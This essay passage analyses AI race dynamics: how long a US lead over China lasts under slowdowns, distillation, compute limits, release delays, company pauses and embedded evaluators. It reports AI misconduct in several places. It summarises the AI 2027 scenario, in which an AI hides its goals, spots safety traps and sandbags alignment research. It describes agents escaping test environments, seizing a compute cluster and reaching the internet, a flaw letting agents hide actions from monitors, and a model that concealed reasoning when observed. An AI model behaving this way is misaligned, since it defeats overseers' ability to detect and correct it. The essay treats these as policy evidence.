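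Another change concerns the price of safety. In Armstrong's model, a given amount of safety costs every team the same, however capable its AI is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which the political scientist Robert Trager wrote with co-authors, drops that assumption. In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), companies divide their resources between performance and safety, and the safety they achieve is:

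s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Here X is what the company spends on safety, p is the performance of its AI, and A and α describe how productive its safety research is. If θ is above zero, safety becomes more expensive as performance rises, which the paper calls a safety tax. For example, if α and θ are both one half, a company that quadruples its AI's performance gets half as much safety for the same money, and it has to quadruple its safety spending to restore the earlier level of safety.

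This is a problem for anyone who wants to race first, because racing produces the lead but also increases the amount of safety work that has to be done in that time. A country could finish the race with twice the lead and more than twice the work. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so the size of this increase is unknown. Amodei would add that more capable models also teach researchers more.

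Real people who fall behind may also act less calmly than the follower in Armstrong's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is weak evidence of how governments behave, but the finding matters because a follower may finish its own AI a few months after the leader, having taken more risks to catch up. The 2013 model leaves this out because its race ends with the first AI, so the follower's carelessness does no harm once it has lost.

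### Seven months at half speed

None of these models measures a lead in months, but a simple example is enough to do so. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both sides normally move at a speed of 1, meaning one month of progress per month. The leader then slows to 0.5.

If the rival advances independently, it gains half a month on the leader every month and closes the gap in 14 months. The leader makes seven months of progress in that time, so it gets seven extra months for safety work, exactly the number Amodei's rule gives.

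Now suppose that half of the rival's progress comes from following the leader. That half slows down when the leader does, so the rival's speed falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. It closes the gap by a quarter of a month every month, so the gap lasts 28 months. In that time the leader makes 14 months of progress, so it gains 14 extra months.

In general, let G be the gap, v the leader's speed and f the share of the rival's progress that comes from following. The time until the gap closes is:

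T = G / ((1 − f)(1 − v))

The extra time for safety work is (1 − v) × T, which simplifies to G / (1 − f).

| Leader's speed | Rival's progress from following | Gap closes after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | None | 28 months | 7 months |
| 0.75 | Half | 56 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | None | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0 | None | 7 months | 7 months |
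| 0 | Half | 14 months | 14 months |

The second formula doesn't include the leader's speed, so a gentle slowdown and a complete stop use up the same lead and gain the same extra time in total. A stop gives researchers all of that time with the models they have now, while a slowdown spreads it over increasingly capable models. Amodei's remark about the weak models of 2023 implies that a leader should save some of its lead for later models, though it then risks waiting too long.

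The figure of one half in this example is an assumption. The Institute for Progress estimates how distillation affects the size of the gap rather than China's speed, but its estimate leads to a similar answer. If China's own research would have left it 13 to 14 months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, a leader moving at half speed would stay ahead for 26 to 28 months. Amodei's limit would then allow about twice as much time as it appears to, because the relevant lead is how far China would trail without help.

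If American companies blocked all of China's copying, China would fall back to about 13 months behind, but it would no longer slow down when the leader did. The leader could gain 13 extra months, compared with 14 if the copying continued, so on these numbers a perfect crackdown would not raise the maximum. It would leave a larger reserve, because a leader that gained six extra months would still be seven months ahead, rather than four. Supporters who also want to stop the copying can count either the wider gap or a rival that slows down with the leader, but if they count both in full, they count the same months twice.

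Chip controls don't have this problem, because they slow the work that Chinese companies do by themselves. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. If every Chinese laboratory slowed down that much, American companies could move at half speed without the gap closing. The Business Times also reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which may not appear until 2027.

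These are early reports from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose. Moonshot has also denied that Kimi K3's performance was due to distillation. Still, the delays are some of the first direct evidence that Chinese companies' speed depends on what they can get from abroad.

The formula also assumes that a rival that catches up will keep advancing. thezvi doubts this and thinks the American lead is even safer than Amodei believes, especially against the possibility that China would push the frontier far forward. A company that has saved money by following others must pay for its own failed experiments once nobody is ahead of it. China might therefore stay level with the United States for some time before pulling ahead, though a leader worried about military domination would not want to rely on that.

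### Compute limits and release delays

ChinaTalk's analysis of December 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to two policies. Under the first, the government restricts what AI companies use for research, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect.

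The rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the lead would shrink if American laboratories used less of their compute. At the present compute ratio of 16 to one, the lead before distillation is 13 months. If they used only half of their compute, the ratio would be eight to one and the lead would be 9.75 months. If they used a quarter, the lead would be 6.5 months.

How much of that survives depends on how distillation works when the gap is small. If it always cancels half the lead, about five months remain after the first cut and three after the second. If it always cancels 6.5 months, about three months remain after the first cut and none after the second. The first assumption seems more realistic, since a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. The calculation therefore supports ChinaTalk's position for moderate limits, but anyone proposing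 to cut compute by three-quarters would need better evidence.

The second policy is to delay releases. Companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model, and use the extra time to test it. Suppose following the United States is worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between publicly available models might shrink, but the gap between the best models each country has, including unreleased ones, would probably stay the same and might grow.

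A release delay protects the lead well because it doesn't slow capabilities, but for the same reason it gives little protection against losing control of AI. It helps against dangers that begin when customers get access to a model, such as hackers using it for attacks. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents behind it were running on models that OpenAI had not released. Fist and Khan recount that those models first broke out of a closed test environment and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

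A longer delay would also widen the gap between the models that companies use internally and those available to the public. Fist and Khan warn that this gap could give a few companies more power over everyone else. ChinaTalk suggests that the government could combine compute limits with release delays. The limits would provide the slowdown, and the delays could recover some of the lead lost to it.

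ChinaTalk concludes that all this makes a stronger case for American regulation without a Chinese agreement. That seems right for rules that cause a delay of a few months, but it is less clear for the year or two that Amodei wants.

### Is the time enough?

In the worked example, using the whole lead for safety work gives seven to 14 extra months and leaves no reserve. Even 14 months is near the lower end of Amodei's year or two and far short of Lifland's many years.

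Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the possible situations by how much time they allow in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025):

- **Plan A:** A strong international agreement removes most of the pressure to race, and development can slow down for a long period, perhaps ten years.
- **Plan B:** The US government makes lead time for American companies a top national security priority, which provides one to three years for work on misalignment.
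- **Plan C:** The government does little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful ones and willing to spend much of that time on safety.
- **Plan D:** The leading company won't spend much of its lead, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

An American slowdown without China's consent falls between Plan C and the lower end of Plan B, assuming the whole country slows down together. The lead in Plan C is measured against any careless competitor, American or foreign, and the best American companies are often much closer to each other than to China. If one company slowed down by seven months on its own, another American company could easily overtake it after two. The seven months become available only if rules bind all American companies, as Amodei's second step requires.

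How much any of these periods would help depends on how researchers use them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 doesn't share the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it, and it hides this.

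OpenBrain's researchers have warning signs but no proof. Their probes, which check a model's internals for patterns associated with deception, keep raising alarms, but probes also raise false alarms. The researchers set traps in which a model could misbehave with no apparent risk of being caught, but Agent-4 recognises them because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. They also deliberately train misaligned models and find that their methods would not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. This result shows only that Agent-4 could be deceiving them.

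An extra year could help with this sort of uncertainty. Researchers could work out how often the probes are wrong, build traps that look like ordinary work, and test each method on models whose faults they already know. They would need capable models to study, but not more capable ones every month.

In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and goes back to weaker models that people can monitor. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the company's plan from that point. OpenBrain first trains Safer-1, an AI researcher that is still misaligned but is under control because it has to reason in English that people can read. AI systems then do most of the thinking and all of the programming. People read the experiment reports and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and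 argue with each other about them.

The plan needs AI labour because the work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. A leader with 12 months to do 20 years of research must work 20 times as fast as human researchers could. So the lead is long enough only if AI systems can do most of the safety work before anyone fully trusts them.

There is some evidence that AI models could do part of the safety research. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The difference is large, but it comes from a company testing its own product against two people on one problem with a measurable score. Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no such score. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 exploits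 this by deliberately doing poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, while most of the research goes on as normal.

The scenario can't show that this plan would work. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but they first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, and then wrote the slowdown because they also wanted a more hopeful ending. Their more recent work doesn't rely on a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a follow-up scenario in which the American president proposes a joint system of regulation to China, and China agrees. People who have spent years working through these scenarios now put their hopes in an agreement, which suggests that they don't expect the lead to be long enough.

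### A month of lead under recursive self-improvement

So far, a one-month lead has meant a month of progress at the ordinary pace. Recursive self-improvement would speed up progress, so a company could do more with the same lead. *AI 2027* measures this effect with a research multiplier, which is the number of months a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one month with AI. Better algorithms account for about half of current AI progress, and more compute accounts for the rest.

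Shortly before Agent-4 appears in the scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 25 times the ordinary rate, and DeepCent at 10 times. If OpenBrain kept up its speed for the last two months, its lead is worth 50 months, or just over four years, of ordinary algorithmic progress.

OpenBrain's lead in capability has grown enormously, but it gives OpenBrain only two to five months to be careful, not four years. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent could close the gap in five months at its current speed, and sooner as its own AI improved.

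A slowdown would give OpenBrain little more time than a stop. If OpenBrain returned to ordinary human speed, a multiplier of 1, while DeepCent stayed at 10, DeepCent would gain nine months of progress on it every month. It would close the gap in about five and a half months, only a couple of weeks later than if OpenBrain had stopped. When research is this fast, slowing to a speed that people can follow comes close to stopping, although Amodei presents pacing as a moderate alternative to a pause.

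AI speeds up research, but not the people who have to check it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster once Agent-4 arrives, which is about a year's worth every week. If outside evaluators took a month to run a safety test, their results would be about four years' worth of progress out of date, unless the company stopped changing the model during the test.

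AI would accelerate safety research too, but perhaps by less. For example, a project might take people ten months, including one month of checking results and deciding what to do next. If people still do that month's work but AI does the rest 25 times as fast, the project takes about 1.4 months. Doubling the AI's speed cuts that to about 1.2 months, saving less than a week. A company could save more time by skipping the checks, and a close rival would tempt it to do so.

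AI progress may never reach these speeds. Fist and Khan say that shortages of compute or diminishing returns might keep progress at its current rate, though they can't rule out jumps as large as Claude Mythos every week or even every day. In *AI 2027* itself, extreme multipliers don't last. A multiplier of 100 would use up five to ten years of remaining improvements in 18 to 37 days, after which progress would level off. If the leader hadn't used its lead for safety work by then, the lead would be worth much less, because a follower could catch up.

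All this favours using the lead early, before AI systems do most of the research. A seven-month lead then still amounts to roughly seven months of progress, and researchers can understand what changed from one model to the next. But the models are also less capable, so studying them reveals less about the systems people fear most. Amodei's proposed speed limits on automated AI research would prolong this stage, but they would also make the leader give up its multiplier while China was still free to increase its own.

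## Whether the leader slows down once ahead

A seven-month lead does nothing for safety if the leader uses it to pull further ahead. In the worked comparison, racing first and restraining later beat restraint now only if the probability that the leader would switch to restraint was above 60%, or above 90% for someone who gives loss of control double weight. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the best evidence is what American companies and the American government did when they had several chances to slow down in 2026.

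### A company's lead and a country's lead

The American lead over China is the lead of whichever American company is in front, and that company's closest rivals are also American. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei's November essay puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months.

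A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next company. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, also American, and seven months ahead of China. A stops for seven months to work on safety, as the plan requires. B reaches A's level after two months and keeps going, so the pause delays the American frontier by only two months, and A restarts five months behind B. If B had stopped instead, the frontier would not have slowed at all.

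A company that pauses alone may also fall further behind as AI improves. 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but a competitor whose AI could do all the work of AI research might make several months of progress in that time. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody knows whether research would speed up that much, but OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

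A national slowdown therefore needs several companies to choose to slow down. If four companies each have an 80% chance of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The blogger Alberto thinks that only Anthropic and OpenAI matter at the frontier, and with two companies the chance is 64%. For four companies to have a combined chance above the 60% threshold, each would need a chance of about 88%. Real companies don't decide independently, and each would be more willing to slow down if it knew the others would too. This raises the combined chance only if they can make promises to each other and check that they are kept.

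### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law makes such promises risky. Competitors can violate the Sherman Act by agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to slow down AI development could look like such a restriction, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

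Two senior federal antitrust officials were sceptical of the proposed waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for companies to cooperate on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

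Woodward had in mind a 2014 statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement is a good model for sharing warnings about a vulnerability or a misbehaving model, but doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI systems or when to release them. Companies can therefore share such warnings fairly safely without knowing whether they may agree to slow down in response.

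A law that binds each company separately would avoid the antitrust problem, since no company would have to make an agreement with a competitor. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it doesn't explain all of the companies' inaction, since it has never stopped one from pausing alone or giving evaluators more access.

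Even with a waiver, the companies would have to define a slower pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he thought pacing was a better idea than a pause.

### A finish line that can move

None of the plans specifies a lead at which racing must end. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead and Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months are hopes and illustrations, and nobody has promised to slow down on reaching them. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a lead "as large as possible", which no country can be sure it has reached. Qian found no clear answer in Washington either.

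Without a number for how large a lead is enough, almost any news about China becomes a reason to continue. If Chinese models fall from seven months behind to ten, a supporter of speed can say that the strategy is working and should continue. If the gap narrows to four months, the same person can say there is no lead to spare. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but if both are accepted, no measurement would ever start the slowdown. Someone satisfied with a ten-month lead in models can also switch to worrying about China's robots or its electricity supply.

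The threshold for slowing down can also move closer. Amodei rejected a substantial slowdown in January 2026 but asked for one in September because his estimate of the danger had changed. He did not wait for the lead that the earlier plans required. A vague threshold leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, so the argument depends heavily on who that is.

One remedy is to tie restraint to what models can do, regardless of the size of the lead. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a company whose model reached a defined capability level would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before developing the model further or deploying it. 80,000 Hours favors this approach because the delay lasts only as long as the safety problem does. But it adds that, for now, each company sets its own thresholds,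 evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds at any time.

### February to August 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

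This is race-then-restrain on the scale of one company, and it has the same weakness: somebody has to judge what counts as significant. With American rivals only a few months apart, the condition for a pause might rarely be met. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable requirements. Both companies thus announced in advance that competition could excuse them from restraint, which is strong evidence against a high probability that a leader would switch to restraint. Neither company had a comfortable lead, so this evidence doesn't show what either would do with one.

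At the end of July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter asking governments to slow development. These employees knew the companies from inside, and their appeal suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down unaided. But employees don't set training schedules, so the letter is weak evidence of what their managers would do.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Axios reported that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more tests on its new model, Astra. Astra recognized that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company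 that they couldn't establish whether it was safe.

The company was therefore willing to give up weeks of training to fix its security, but unwilling to hold back a finished model when nobody could show that it was safe. Race-then-restrain depends more on the second kind of decision, because at the danger point there may be no incident to fix, and the only reason to stop may be a lack of good evidence that the model is safe.

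Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were reacting to their own failures, and neither tied its pause to the size of its lead.

### The promises and refusals of September

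Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies would have to slow down together with Anthropic, had endorsed versions of the proposal. Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators.

Endorsing the idea was easy, though, and none of them named an amount or a date. Their statements are consistent with the trust dilemma described earlier, in which each side will hold back if the others do. They are equally consistent with the executives expecting the government to refuse and seeing no harm in agreeing. Google's behaviour since then doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Freedom Bunker, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but a company that will slow down only when everyone does would also have released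 them.

President Trump refused within days, writing that "whoever wins AI, wins". His refusal matters more than the endorsements, because the companies need the government for both a law and an antitrust waiver. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period for AI in 2027 and 2028, before Trump's term ends in January 2029. If that forecast is right, a president who has said he wants to win the race would have to use the lead to slow down. He may change his mind after a worse accident, as Amodei did over eight months, but we can't tell from the events of 2026 how likely that is.

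OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

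Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that earlier in the year METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

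OpenAI made a more expensive decision in the same weeks. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a model whose safety was in doubt. Shelving Astra's release is better evidence of restraint than either training pause, but it was still a decision about customers' access, and OpenAI resumed training its most capable models three days later.

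On 29 September the companies and the president agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which executives pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the policing to them. The accord is voluntary, and its pledge on auditors covers checks on what companies do rather than how fast they go. Depending on how much the evaluators get to see, the pledge could still raise the switch probability indirectly, since a company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals have done so.

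### How far the evaluators got

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

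Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories that the two defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

OpenAI took a month longer and offered less. In October it fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

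The terms vary by organization. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. They can publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

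Transluce's six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. OpenAI isn't paying for it but must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a rival company would learn nothing about those models from the public report. This restriction is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on such a model.

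Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. By December, Anthropic had kept most of its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started pilots that might grow into what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

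### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, came with the most substantial act of restraint of the year. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

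Unlike the summer pauses, this one didn't follow a particular incident. Amodei said it wasn't prompted by a security failure or a credible fear of one. He called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, which seems fair, since it is about a fifth of a seven-month lead and close to the quarter he had suggested spending in 2025. This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will slow down as a precaution.

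But only one company delayed. Google says its newest Gemini model ranks first on one index of coding agents, and if Google or OpenAI keeps advancing at full speed, Anthropic's delay may not slow frontier AI development in the US at all. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. An extension while competitors pull ahead would be much stronger evidence of its willingness to slow down than the first six weeks were.

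A smaller rule may show how far a company feels it can slow down on its own. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on later models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference is what one would expect if Anthropic thinks a long wait is right but can't keep to one unless its competitors do too, though there may be other reasons for it, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment.

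### What the government required

By December, the federal government had not required any American company to slow down. Amodei's five principles were still a proposal. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain anyone who wanted to game them. He points out that Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the framework it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53.

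Officials did act in other ways. The FTC opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make a company more careful by making the next accident more expensive, but the company still decides how fast to develop AI.

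The binding federal rule of that month, the Commerce Department's limit on renting chips abroad, was aimed at China. So Washington has started to enforce the part of race-then-restrain that holds the rival back, while leaving the leader's restraint voluntary. Estimates of the switch probability should account for this difference, because building the lead appeals to an administration that wants to win and doesn't commit it to slowing down later.

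Public opinion may change this. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Jasmine Sun, a writer who discussed the September events on ChinaTalk, thought the public had come to see the companies as reckless but doubted that AI would be among anyone's top five voting issues.

### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Critics have a simpler explanation for Anthropic's behaviour: a slowdown benefits the leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way.

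Karpf is particularly sceptical of the evaluators. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are there because the government insists on it and can impose heavy fines. But an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

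From the political right, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the related argument that heavy regulation would strangle newcomers because only established companies can afford it. It also traces personal ties between Anthropic and METR, an evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies. METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine says that Anthropic is paying a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports instead that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that time, but it confirms that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already do business together.

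Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", for the sake of its mission. He doesn't say how much, and thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing to its own disadvantage. The delay to the next model is easier to check, and only Anthropic is hurt by it.

Amodei also asked for binding rules, and their details fit the self-interest theory badly. A company that wanted protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. His plan would let regulators block Anthropic's own models. He also agrees with Karpf on the main point, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large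 technology companies "as a complete solution".

Of the requests, the antitrust waiver deserves the most suspicion, because it would let the largest companies discuss limiting development among themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, raises another concern, that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules aimed at them.

A leader's motives affect the switch probability less than they seem to. A company that profits from a slowdown is more likely to support one, but it may support the limits that hurt its competitors and resist those that hurt itself. Its response to a rule that costs it money would show whether it does this. Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy doesn't depend on motives. If nobody knows how to control the systems that the race produces, a sincere leader is in as much danger as a cynical one.

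### A gift to China?

Other critics think any slowdown would be too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy reports three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. China gains influence over developing countries that build on its models. Amodei wants a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if it is dangerous, which is impossible once anyone can download and alter it.

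Leavy is right that American companies would find it harder to compete for those users if every frontier model had to remain under its developer's control. His claim about superintelligence is weaker, at least for short delays. A 90-day wait is much shorter than a lead of six to 12 months, and ChinaTalk's analysis suggested that moderate limits would use up only part of that lead. The delays could add up, though, if each new generation of American models had to wait and China's did not.

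Leavy doesn't say how large a lead would have to be before slowing down stopped being a gift to China. If slowing down with a seven-month lead is self-sabotage, then by the same reasoning so is slowing down with a 24-month lead, because China would gain ground in either case. Someone who accepts his argument has no reason to build a lead in order to slow down later, only to keep racing.

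## How the rival responds to being outpaced

The Chinese government can react to what the United States does, but the calculations so far assumed that China's speed doesn't depend on the leader's choices. If the Chinese government believes it is about to lose something vital, it could sabotage American projects, push its companies to skip safety tests, or even start a war. Any of these could reduce safety by more than an American slowdown would increase it.

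### The suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both sides will then cut corners on safety to win. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

The argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark states this premise, but it is easy to miss because the word "suicide" already assumes it. If researchers solved the control problem a year before AGI, the first country to build it would have a powerful system it could control, and the contest would be an arms race after all. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think people could lose control of AI, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not".

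His evidence is that AI companies spend far less on control than on capabilities, that safety researchers have been resigning in protest, and that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He also challenges anyone to publish a real plan for controlling AGI, and doesn't accept that a company might be keeping one secret, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to keep control of its AI. This is good evidence that nobody had a solution in 2024, but weaker evidence that nobody will find one in time.

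Tegmark also qualifies the premise. He thinks a solution is highly unlikely if companies simply keep scaling rapidly. A supporter of race-then-restrain can agree, since the lead is meant to allow a stop to rapid scaling before it is too late. His argument is therefore much stronger against the 2024 entente strategy, which did not include a slowdown by the democracies, than against Amodei's plan of September 2026. His claim that China will respond by racing applies to both plans.

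Tegmark's proposal doesn't depend on one country having a lead. Countries would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, as fast as they liked within national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that they can control it, much as new drugs need approval. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow. A commenter on the essay objected that the only way to win is through an agreement, which is different from refusing to race. Tegmark and the commenter disagree about whether a country has any reason to stop if its rival doesn't.

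### A game with numbers

A small game shows what the answer depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. The payoffs are invented:

- If both pause, each gets 5.
- A country that wins the race gets 10, and the loser gets −5.
- If there is a catastrophe, both get −20.
- If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when one country races and 20% when both do. The expected payoffs are:

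- Racing while the rival pauses: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Pausing while the rival races: 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−20) = −6.5
- Racing while the rival races: 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5)) + 0.2 × (−20) = −2

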